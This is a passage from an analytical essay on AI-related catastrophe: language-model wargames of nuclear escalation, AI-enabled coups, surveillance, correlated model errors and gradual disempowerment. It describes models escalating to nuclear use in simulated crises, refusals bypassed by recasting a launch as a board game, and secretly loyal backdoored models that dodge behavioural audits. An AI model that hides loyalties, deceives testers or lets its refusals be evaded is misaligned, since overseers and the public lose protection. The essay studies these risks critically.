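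Two other results matter more for advice. The simulated players behaved much the same whether the researchers described them as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths", and their discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues called a "farcical harmony". A leader who asked such a model to simulate a debate among his advisers would therefore see little disagreement. GPT-3.5 also fired on the Chinese vessels more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalating the crisis. The president would hardly have expected this, though it may have happened because the first priority was to protect American lives.

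### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in a game about nuclear war. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number, with 1,000 for all-out war, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions.

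| Model | Reached 450 or more (tactical use) | Reached 850 or more (strategic threat) | Reached 1,000 (all-out war) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne's paper and press reports both use the study's best-known figure, 95%, for two different things. Payne writes that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of the games (20 out of 21), meaning alerts, posturing and demonstrations without using a weapon against the enemy. Payne also writes that tactical nuclear use, which the paper defines as level 450 or above, occurred in 95% of the games. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reported both that the models launched nuclear strikes in 95% of the games and that 95% included nuclear signalling.

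The second figure probably overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons. A threat to destroy the enemy's cities has a level of 850, so a model that went straight from signalling to this threat would pass 450 without using a nuclear weapon. In one game, Claude's stated reason for choosing the threat was that it stayed "below actual nuclear use".

All-out war was much rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two cases came from a rule that sometimes replaced a model's action with a more extreme one to simulate accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of them and a large but limited nuclear campaign in the other.

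Deadlines seemed to have a large effect on GPT-5.2, which reached level 450 in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so Payne could not be sure that time pressure was the only cause. No model chose any of the eight options for concession, even when losing.

The rules partly explain this aggression. On each turn, territory moved towards the side that had escalated further, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made a concession would therefore usually lose territory, and nobody suffered the effects of a nuclear strike. Some of the models' apparent preference for nuclear war may be skilful play. The study also had no human comparison group, and Payne acknowledged that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every result.

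### From playing a leader to advising one

In Payne's games, the models chose the actions and the software carried them out. No human leader took part, so the results don't show how often a president would follow similar advice. A president might reject a recommendation to use nuclear weapons out of horror or distrust of the machine, or accept it because he had six minutes left to decide and saw no better option.

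But some of the models' tendencies could do harm even if the president made every decision himself. A model that never makes concessions may also leave them off a list of options. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended partly because President Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, and a list of increasingly severe threats would not have included that option. If a model also becomes more aggressive when it has a deadline, its advice will be most aggressive when the president has the least time to question it.

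Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing advice in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked each model every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of their answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

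These models look far more restrained than Payne's, although GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, and a single extreme choice was enough for a game to count. If a model had an independent 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, it would do so at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games. The rest probably comes from the set-up, since the benchmark's models had no opponent to beat and no territory to lose. Neither study is clearly the better guide to a real crisis, where there is an opponent but an adviser doesn't win points for escalating.

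Jensen and colleagues also found that the models' advice often changed when the same question was repeated. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. An aide who disliked the first answer could keep asking until he got one he liked, then show the president only that one. More consistent advice was not necessarily more cautious, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also recommended nuclear use most often.

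The models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of their answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. This gap could reflect real differences in strategy rather than bias. For three of the models, adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike also raised the rate, by up to eight percentage points. An official who writes the question can therefore influence the answer without telling the model what to recommend.

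A model's refusal to discuss nuclear strikes depends on how the question is worded. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine models in the study took part when the researchers described the decision as a move in a board game. Jensen and colleagues report that some of the models recommended a strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English.

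None of these studies measured how the advice affects a leader. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their multiple-choice questions left out normal responses such as asking for more information. They leave research on how people and models interact to future work. A useful experiment would give human teams the same crisis with and without AI advice, and plant errors in some of the advice to see who notices.

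### How AI could make a crisis safer

AI could also prevent a nuclear war. The defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) that it could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and making a country's ability to retaliate more resilient, provided people kept using their own judgement.

The detector in the example gives a false alarm about once every three years. If AI cut the rate from one in 1,000 days to one in 100,000, there would be a false alarm about once every 270 years. Even if the prior probability of an attack on a given day were only 1 in 100,000, an alarm would then be 50% likely to be real. Reducing false alarms this much would probably help more than any improvement in how leaders respond to them.

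It is hard to know whether a detector is that good. Engineers can't wait centuries to count its false alarms, and they have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to test it on. They have to use simulations, which may leave out the kind of rare coincidence that caused the Soviet satellites' false alarm in 1983. If leaders wrongly believed the lower false-alarm rate, they would trust false alarms more than they do now.

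AI could also give a president more time to decide. If it cut the analysis of a warning from eight minutes to two, the president would have six more minutes, perhaps enough for radar to confirm or contradict the satellites. This helps only if governments use the time to wait. They could instead demand a decision six minutes earlier, much as American commanders used Maven's speed to attack more targets.

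A resilient ability to retaliate would help even more, because a president who is sure that his submarines will survive can wait to see whether the attack is real instead of launching before the enemy's missiles land. But AI may also help his enemy find the submarines, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed out. Which effect will be stronger depends on technical details that neither side is likely to publish.

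In 2026, Scharre and Depp wrote in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, that bringing AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They reported that some work continued, for example on the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems, but that the Pentagon was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

This is reassuring about launch systems but less so about advice. A president in a nuclear crisis would probably depend on many of the same analysts and software as in any other crisis. AI could therefore shape the president's view of an enemy's intentions even if no one had approved its use in nuclear operations.

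### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel.

BusinessLIVE quotes the White House as saying that US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, and reports that China's official summary echoed this. Scharre and Depp call the joint statement a valuable first step. It rules out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but it covers only the final decision. A president who approved an AI's recommendation after 30 seconds would still have made that decision, and the statement does not limit the use of AI to produce the warnings, summaries and predictions he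 received beforehand.

In December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which concerns the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution covers more than the launch decision, because these systems include the networks that carry warnings and orders. But resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so nuclear-armed states have no legal duty to follow them. The resolution also might not cover an intelligence summary from an ordinary analysis office, even if the summary reached the president during a nuclear crisis.

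Xi and President Trump reached a further understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Describing it in a television interview the next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that humans should always be involved in any military decisions AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a Chinese account in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

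Bessent's version covers more than nuclear weapons, but its terms are looser than those of 2024. A human can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, and Bessent did not explain which military actions count as major. The understanding covers actions, not advice, so an AI could write the assessment, predict the enemy's next move and rank the responses without breaking it. It is also hard to know what the leaders agreed to, because the public has only a minister's spoken summary and each government's own account.

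On the day of that meeting, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) shows that they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but did not mention AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and that Putin said nobody would have to comply. The dialogue could cover AI advice, but the declaration does not require it.

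Governments would find it hard to promise more than this. No inspector could check whether an AI had drafted a paragraph in a secret briefing, and a complete ban would also rule out better warning systems. Governments may get further by improving leaders' other sources of information. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. A president who receives a warning could then call the other side and get an answer that might be a lie but would not come from the sensor that raised the alarm.

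## Seizing power with AI in place of human supporters

Anyone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to carry out orders, and technicians to keep television stations and payment systems running. Any of these people may refuse. If AI did their work, a small group could attempt a coup with far fewer supporters.

There are two main kinds of coup. In a military coup, part of the armed forces removes the government. In an executive coup, a head of state who gained office legally gets rid of the courts, legislature and other institutions that limit his power, often over several years.

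### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose that a plot needs n people, that each of them refuses with probability r, and that one refusal is enough to stop it. If they all decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is:

(1 − r)ⁿ

If r is 5%, a plot that needs 100 people has a 0.6% chance of success, while one that needs ten has a 60% chance. AI that did the work of 90 people would make success about a hundred times more likely, even if the remaining ten were no more willing than before.

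People watch each other before deciding whether to support a coup. Singh's *Seizing Power*, which draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants, describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that soldiers can't easily tell whether a coup will succeed and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, so most try to join the likely winner. Plotters capture radio stations and announce that the generals support them, because soldiers who believe the announcement will help make it true.

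To include this in the model, suppose the plot has a 90% chance of looking like a winner, in which case each person has a 1% chance of refusing, and a 10% chance of looking like a loser, in which case each person has a 41% chance of refusing. The average chance of refusal is still 5%, but the results are very different.

| What the plot needs | Success if people decide independently | Success if they follow the likely winner |
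|---|---|---|
| All of 100 people | 0.6% | 33% |
| At least 90 of 100 people | 99% | 90% |
| All of 10 people | 60% | 81% |

When people follow each other's decisions, a plot that one refusal would stop is much more likely to succeed, because refusals cluster in the same attempts and leave more attempts with none. A plot that could survive ten refusals is slightly less likely to succeed, because forty people may now refuse at once. AI also makes less difference. Replacing 90 of the 100 people raises the chance of success from 33% to 81%, an increase of about two and a half times, compared with a hundred times when people decide independently.

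These numbers are invented, but the right-hand column fits history better for plots that need everyone. According to Singh, about half of all coups succeed, although many need large numbers of people. Plotters also tend to wait until they expect support, so their record doesn't show how an average plot would do.

### Coups that people stopped

Coups have been stopped by the refusal of civilians, conscripts and elite troops to cooperate. In March 1920, after rebel troops installed Wolfgang Kapp in Berlin, civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank would not give him money and a general strike shut down the city. He gave up within a week. In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers, and President de Gaulle went on air to forbid soldiers to obey them. Many conscripts who heard him on their transistor radios stopped cooperating, and the coup collapsed in days. In Moscow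 in August 1991, elite commandos declined to storm the Russian parliament, and that coup failed on its third day.

An executive coup may need soldiers too. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the troops avoided using force, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote against martial law. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

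AI would have helped some of these plotters more than others. Kapp could have replaced his clerks with software, but not the tram drivers. The generals in Algiers needed soldiers who would obey them regardless of what they heard on the radio, and armed robots could in principle have filled that role.

A leader can also replace the people who refuse. In October 1973, US President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office, and the next official in line carried out the order. But their refusal contributed to a public outcry that helped force Nixon from office ten months later. An AI system in the attorney general's place might have carried out the order without anyone hearing about it.

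### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove the protection people provide by refusing to support a coup, even in established democracies. The report is about AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and it describes such AI as far beyond the systems of early 2025. It identifies three routes to a coup: AI workers loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

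A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him above everyone else. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country buys robot soldiers during a standoff with a rival. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which should come first, so the robots sometimes carry out his illegal orders. In episode 46 of the AI risk podcast AXRP (2025), Davidson said that American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of their colleagues. He thought current law might allow robots to be programmed to follow the commander-in-chief instead.

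Seizing power this way requires AI that can do a soldier's or an official's job, which is well below superintelligence. A robot doesn't have to fight better than a person if it faces unarmed protesters. Robots that could fully replace soldiers don't exist yet, but AI that could replace many office workers is much closer. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could order a tax audit of every donor to the opposition without relying on thousands of inspectors, any of whom might talk to a newspaper.

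AI could also have a *secret loyalty*, appearing to serve an institution while working for somebody else. In a scenario from Forethought, the head of an AI company replaces his researchers with obedient AI and orders it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models pass the loyalty on until it reaches military systems. Davidson told AXRP that 10% of an army's AI systems might be enough to seize power, provided the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

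This plan would require AI to do nearly all of the company's research, because human staff might notice what was happening. The AI would then have to hide its loyalty from military testers. Such AI could still fall short of superintelligence, though perhaps not by much, and if it could deceive every tester, it might also deceive its owner.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) provides some evidence about a much simpler version. Researchers gave hidden loyalties to test models of three sizes. Audits that examined only the models' behaviour detected few of these loyalties, and did somewhat better, but still poorly, when the auditors knew whom the models served. Checks of the training data reliably found the planted examples. The experiment shows that a loyalty can be hard to detect from a model's behaviour, but not that a model with one could help to overthrow a government.

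*A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that leading AI models already serve millions of military personnel on classified networks, so a model with a hidden loyalty could end up in important places. There are only stories about the rest of the plan to seize power. One, by the AI Futures Project, begins in July 2027 and follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. It assumes that the company's head is power-hungry and leaves readers to judge how dubious that assumption is. A story like this can reveal a missing step in a plan, but it can't show how likely the plan is.

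The last route is for a few executives or officials to keep the strongest AI to themselves and use it for political strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. The gap between their AI and everyone else's matters more than how capable their AI is. In Forethought's most extreme version, one person directs millions of superintelligent systems, which falls outside the catastrophes that need human help. Secretly building a robot army, using years' worth of new technology invented in months, probably falls outside them too. Hacking an army's communications would require much less capable AI.

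In Forethought's most plausible scenario for AI below superintelligence, most officers in an army rely on the same AI system for advice, and a group of plotters hacks it. The plotters use it to tell all the officers at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The system serves the same purpose as a captured radio station, except that the officers are used to trusting its advice. Human soldiers still occupy the buildings, so the plan needs no robots. It could fail if the officers telephoned each other or heard a broadcast like de Gaulle's, so the plotters would have to keep them isolated for a few hours.

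### A decisive advantage through narrow AI

A government might also use AI to gain power over other countries. Turchin and Denkenberger suggested that even narrow AI could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world. It might do this by speeding up work on other military technology, such as biotechnology, or by helping a nuclear superpower's secret service make better use of the armed forces, information and money it already has. They expected this advantage to be much smaller than a superintelligence's, and thought using it might require a physical war.

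Turchin (2021), in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, explained that the more a state supplies to an AI it owns, the less capable the AI has to be. An AI connected to the state's surveillance network doesn't have to guess what people are doing. If the state gives it control of existing weapons, it doesn't have to invent new ones, and if the state provides money and computers, it doesn't have to escape to find them. Turchin's example includes a "mild superintelligence", but the same reasoning applies to weaker systems.

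This scenario is weakest in explaining how the AI would turn these resources into victory. Turchin and Denkenberger proposed treating geopolitics as a board game, because AI was already superhuman at several board games. But war is harder to learn, because a program can't replay it millions of times to find out which moves lose, and opponents can change the rules by forming alliances or threatening nuclear retaliation. A secret service with excellent AI might more easily gain a strategic advantage large enough to do catastrophic damage, but not to rule the world.

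### Keeping power with surveillance

A leader who has taken power has to keep others from taking it from him. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) concludes from earlier research that authoritarian rule lasts longest when it combines subtle methods, such as manipulating information, with repression aimed at particular people before they can act. AI is well suited to this because it can search the records of millions of people for likely opponents.

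*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains that a human security force limits what a government can do. Its members can refuse orders, and because they come from the population, a government that harms the population too much may lose their support. AI could weaken both limits by taking over much of the force's work. It might also predict unrest and help a government stop it before officials feel any pressure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that automated administration removes human discretion from ordinary decisions. If a program processes every file, an official can no longer protect someone from the state by quietly losing theirs.

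The best-documented case of such surveillance is in Xinjiang, in western China. Police there have used a system that combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and other sources to pick out people for investigation. Leaked government documents show that in one week of June 2017 the system flagged about 24,000 people in the south of the region as suspicious, and officials sent more than 15,000 of them to detention camps.

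Xinjiang is strong evidence that software can help a state repress people on a very large scale. But the Chinese government already had firm control of the region, so the case is not evidence about seizing power. The state also still needed police and guards to make the arrests and run the camps, and any of them could in principle have refused.

Such a system can be useful even if most of the people it flags are the wrong ones. Suppose that a region of ten million people has 1,000 protest organisers, and that the software flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 organisers and about 100,000 other people. No fair court would accept evidence that was wrong 99% of the time, but a government willing to detain the innocent could use it to catch 90% of the organisers.

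Surveillance has not always been enough to keep a government in power. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in a country of 16 million, plus a huge number of informers. AI could do much of that work for far less money. The East German government knew a great deal about its opponents, but when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in October 1989, it didn't use the force that would have stopped them. Within a month the Berlin Wall was open.

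Some people expect AI to make such a collapse impossible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships". Dictators have more often lost power to insiders than to popular revolts, so replacing the insiders with AI would remove a serious threat. Forethought adds that AI could keep pursuing a leader's goals far into the future, which might solve the problem of succession. Turchin and Denkenberger, however, thought that a worldwide "computer totalitarianism" would be fragile and could collapse completely, as very complex societies often do. It is plausible that AI will help dictators last longer, but there is no evidence yet that it could make their rule permanent.

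### What a plotter would still need people for

Today's military drones and robots depend on people to arm, refuel, transport and repair them. A plotter with 1,000 armed drones would still need technicians, who could refuse to help. Forethought replies that he wouldn't need the whole army, because a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening. A coup may also be over in days, before most of the machines need repairs.

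The need for technicians is therefore a weak protection against a sudden takeover but a better one against long rule, because a ruler has to keep food, electricity and money moving for years. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that a military government in Ghana handed back power because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with it. He thought that sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people whose cooperation such a government needs. But that would require AI and robots that can run most of an economy. That level of capability is much higher than a coup requires and may not be far from superintelligence.

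Another objection is that rivals would have AI too. In late 2026 several companies have models of similar strength, and the models anyone can download are only months behind on cyberattacks. Opponents could use them to look for signs of a plot, secure government computers and answer propaganda. This is a good objection to a coup that relies on exclusive access to AI. A government could weaken it, though, by merging the leading companies into a single project, and limits on who may use dangerous models also leave fewer people with access to the best ones. The objection is much weaker against a coup that relies on a loyal AI workforce, because if a president's AI controls the army's robots, an opponent with equally capable AI but no robots has nothing to fight them with.

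Courts, legislators and journalists would probably notice an attempt to put an army under one man's control, and Forethought expects military testers to be careful. But people can see an executive coup coming and still not stop it. Davidson's main example was Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades that many people considered authoritarian by 2020. Each step in such a coup may look legal, or too small to fight over. Institutions are better at stopping an abrupt attempt, like the one in Seoul, than a series of reforms that each replace a few more officials with software.

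*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that "machine loyalty" would be no loyalty at all, because AI lacks the honour and willingness to sacrifice that keep human supporters loyal, and so AI agents could undermine the regime they serve. But a plotter needs obedience rather than devotion, and people who feel honour are the most likely to refuse him.

A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong summary of Forethought's report, makes a better version of the argument. Someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, because he can't easily use people to control it while he does so. If the AI has aims of its own, he has made it much easier for it to take power itself. Forethought accepts that the AI might take over after such a coup succeeded. This danger should deter a careful plotter, but someone already willing to risk a treason trial may not be very careful.

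### When a coup becomes a global catastrophe

Most coups in history were terrible for one country and had little effect on the rest of the world. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a concentration of power is not by itself a catastrophe, so a coup would still have to lead to great harm that people couldn't prevent or correct.

A dictatorship in a large country can kill more than ten million people without conquering anyone. The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions, by most estimates. Government policies were a main cause, and local officials made it worse by reporting harvests that didn't exist. AI might have given the leaders better figures. But they might also have used it to enforce the same policies more thoroughly, which could have killed more people, since some survived because local officials let them hide grain. A coup could therefore lead to a catastrophe of this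 size within a few years, but only in a country with a very large population and a ruler willing to let it happen.

Forethought argues that a coup in the country that leads in AI could give its new ruler power over other countries too. If AI development became very fast, the leading country might come to dominate all the others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how a small lead could grow even if every country followed the same growth path. Suppose each country's economy doubles in eight years, then in four, then in two, then in one. A country that is one year ahead starts out about 9% richer than its rival. When the rival has completed three doublings, the leader has completed four and is twice as rich. With ordinary exponential growth, the lead would stay at 9%.

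No country has ever grown like this for long, so the argument depends on a forecast about AI. It probably also depends on AI close to superintelligence, since people working with weaker systems would still have to build the factories and run the experiments. Economic dominance also doesn't guarantee control. A ruler twice as rich as his rivals would still face their nuclear weapons, which those rivals might use if they thought waiting another year would leave them defenceless.

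## Harm from many human-AI systems acting at once

Many human-AI systems acting at once could cause a disaster that none of their operators wanted. For example, every bank in a country might use AI to decide when to sell risky loans. A bank that sells early protects its depositors, but if all the banks sell on the same morning, the price collapses and many banks fail. Each manager could defend the decision to sell, and an inspector who examined the banks one at a time would find nothing wrong.

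This kind of structural risk existed long before AI. AI could increase it by giving many institutions the same blind spots, speeding up their reactions to each other, and putting institutions that leave decisions to people at a disadvantage.

### One mistake in ten places

Suppose ten countries' health agencies each judge whether new outbreaks are dangerous, and each misses 1% of the dangerous ones. An agency that spots the danger can warn the others, so a dangerous outbreak goes unnoticed only if all ten miss it. If their errors are independent, the chance of this is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten follow the same AI model, and it also misses 1%, the chance is one in a hundred. Each agency is as accurate as before, so none could tell from its own record that anything had changed.

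Using different models helps only if they make different errors. If a flaw common to all the models causes a tenth of each agency's errors, all ten agencies will still miss one dangerous outbreak in 1,000.

Sharing a model instead lowers the risk when one mistake is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose ten armies each mistake 1% of their neighbours' exercises for attacks. If their errors are independent, at least one army will make this mistake in 9.6% of exercises, compared with 1% if they all use the same model. A common model is therefore most dangerous where institutions act as each other's backup.

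*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different language models make the same mistakes, testing 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong on a question in the first set, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. On the second set, where most questions had ten possible answers, the figures were 42% and 13%.

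Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. This suggests that an institution can't get independent advice just by buying its models from several companies. It doesn't mean that shared failures will become more frequent overall, because better models also make fewer errors.

These percentages apply only to questions that both models got wrong. The risk to the ten health agencies also depends on how often all the models fail on the same question. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives some idea of this, since all 15 models tested were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, all 15 would have failed together on only 0.003% of questions, even with each model wrong half the time. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the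 time on average.

Taking a majority vote among the 15 models didn't help either. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If the models' errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models would be right about 98% of the time even if each model were right only 75% of the time.

Flawed tests may account for some shared errors. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. On seven of these, at least 36 models gave the same answer that was marked wrong, and flaws in the test caused some of that agreement. The same problem could inflate the figures in other studies, though it is unlikely to explain a match rate of 60% across thousands of questions.

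Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms used language models to rank the same applicants, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. With 20 firms ranking people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Part of this gap is harmless, because firms that judge applicants well should reject many of the same people. But an applicant whom the models misjudge has few other firms left that might interview them.

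Shared errors also make models less reliable at checking one another. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake itself.

All of this evidence comes from tests and simulations. It strongly suggests that different models share many errors, but it doesn't show how often institutions would act on those errors without checking, or how much harm would follow.

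### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Critch and Russell (2023) use this "flash crash" in *TASRA* as an example of harm for which nobody in particular was responsible. They write that interactions between many companies' trading programs took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market.

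The two US regulators responsible for these markets published their findings that September. They traced the crash to a large investment fund that wanted to protect itself against falling prices by selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The fund used a program that sold contracts at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price. The regulators described what happened next:

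1. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then tried to get rid of them.
2. With few other buyers around, these programs sold the contracts to each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but together they ended up holding only about 200 more than before.
3. This trading increased the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. At 9%, a rise in volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000 would raise its sales from 900 a minute to 4,500.
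4. The exchange's computers stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price began to recover.
5. Meanwhile, many firms had withdrawn from the market for individual shares. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from what the shares had been worth moments earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

Critch and Russell say people intervened afterwards and reversed the damage. According to the official account, people did cancel the worst trades, but an automatic pause stopped the fall in futures.

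The official account is contested. The company that runs the futures exchange disputed that the fund's program had caused the crash. A British trader who had placed large fake orders in the same market that day later pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation, and experts disagree about how much he contributed. If he contributed a lot, the crash was partly a case of misuse. The programs followed fairly simple rules, so the crash is evidence about fast automated systems in general rather than about modern AI.

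### From markets to power grids and armies

Electricity grids have failed in a similar way. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees and shut down, while a software fault kept the operators from seeing alarms. The electricity moved to other lines and overloaded them. Automatic switches then worked as designed, each disconnecting a line or generator to protect it from damage, which pushed the load onto others. Once the failure spread beyond Ohio, it cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada in less than ten minutes.

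*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) points out that replacing people with AI could increase the harm from such accidents even if the AI makes fewer errors, because one failure in a tightly connected system may bring down the whole system. For example, ten failures that each cut off 10,000 people do less harm than one failure that cuts off a million.

The flash crash is a fairly good analogy for how failures spread through a power grid, but a worse one for how the grid recovers. An exchange can cancel trades, but engineers have to restart power plants one by one. Some parts of the United States went without electricity for four days in the 2003 blackout, which is still far too short to cause a global catastrophe.

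Military escalation within seconds is much less likely than a market crash within seconds, because people still approve most serious military actions. But if it did begin, there would be no equivalent of an exchange to halt both sides, and a missile strike cannot be cancelled afterwards as a trade can.

Faster advice could also reduce the time available to stop an escalation, even if people approve every step. Suppose that two rival countries each have five alert levels, and that each country's AI recommends going one level above the other side. If both start at the lowest level, one reaches the top after four moves. If officials spend six hours discussing each move, this takes a day, and someone might telephone the other government in that time. If they approve each recommendation in two minutes, the four moves take eight minutes. The officials might see each recommendation as a sensible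 precaution.

No documented war has started this way. The flash crash and the blackout show that systems can amplify each other's reactions faster than people can understand them. Whether this could happen between armies depends mostly on how much authority governments give their systems and how long they take to review the systems' advice.

### Pressure to give AI more decisions

Companies may give AI more authority to cut costs as well as to act faster. Suppose a company spends $95 on each product it sells for $100. Its competitors let AI make more of their decisions, cut their costs by 10% and lower their price to $90. If the company matches that price without changing how it works, it loses $5 on every sale. Its managers may think the AI will make dangerous mistakes, but they have to use it anyway, find customers willing to pay more, or close.

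*Position*, the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), argues that pressure like this could eventually cause humans to lose control of the future without a coup or an AI rebellion. The argument has six claims, and the right-hand column below gives a rough judgement of how capable AI must be for each to hold.

| Claim | AI required |
|---|---|
| Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will. | None |
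| People keep them that way openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems need human labour and thought. | None |
| If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want. | AI that can do many jobs more cheaply than people |
| Where the systems already reward harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. | AI that beats people at particular tasks |
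| The systems affect each other, so a failure in one can make others worse. | No more than the two claims above |
| If many of them drift together, people could lose the power to influence events or even to feed themselves. | AI and robots that can do nearly all the work people do |

The fourth claim is the easiest to apply to present AI. A company that makes money by keeping people on its website can use AI to keep them there longer, even if they would rather do something else. The fifth needs no new technology, since companies already use wealth to influence laws. A company that profits from replacing staff with AI can spend some of the profit on lobbying against rules that would slow it down.

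The third claim is partly a matter of degree. A government that replaces a tenth of its clerks still needs the rest, as well as taxes from people who work. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that once a state gets most of its money from taxes on AI profits, it will have less reason to care what its citizens want.

The last claim requires AI that can compete with people in almost every role in society. Such AI need not be superintelligent, since employers might choose a machine that is no better than an average worker because it costs less. The systems of late 2026 don't have the necessary range of abilities, especially for physical work.

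The human contribution also shrinks over time. At first, managers and ministers approve each transfer of decisions to AI, so these are clearly human-AI systems. By the end, there may be no operator whose approval still matters, and the case then no longer counts as a catastrophe that needs human help.

How people would lose economic power is disputed. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic argument unconvincing as stated. It accepts that people might stop earning wages, but objects that a small fraction of them would still own capital that brought in a large income. On that view, the likely danger is that only a few very rich people would have influence, not that nobody would.

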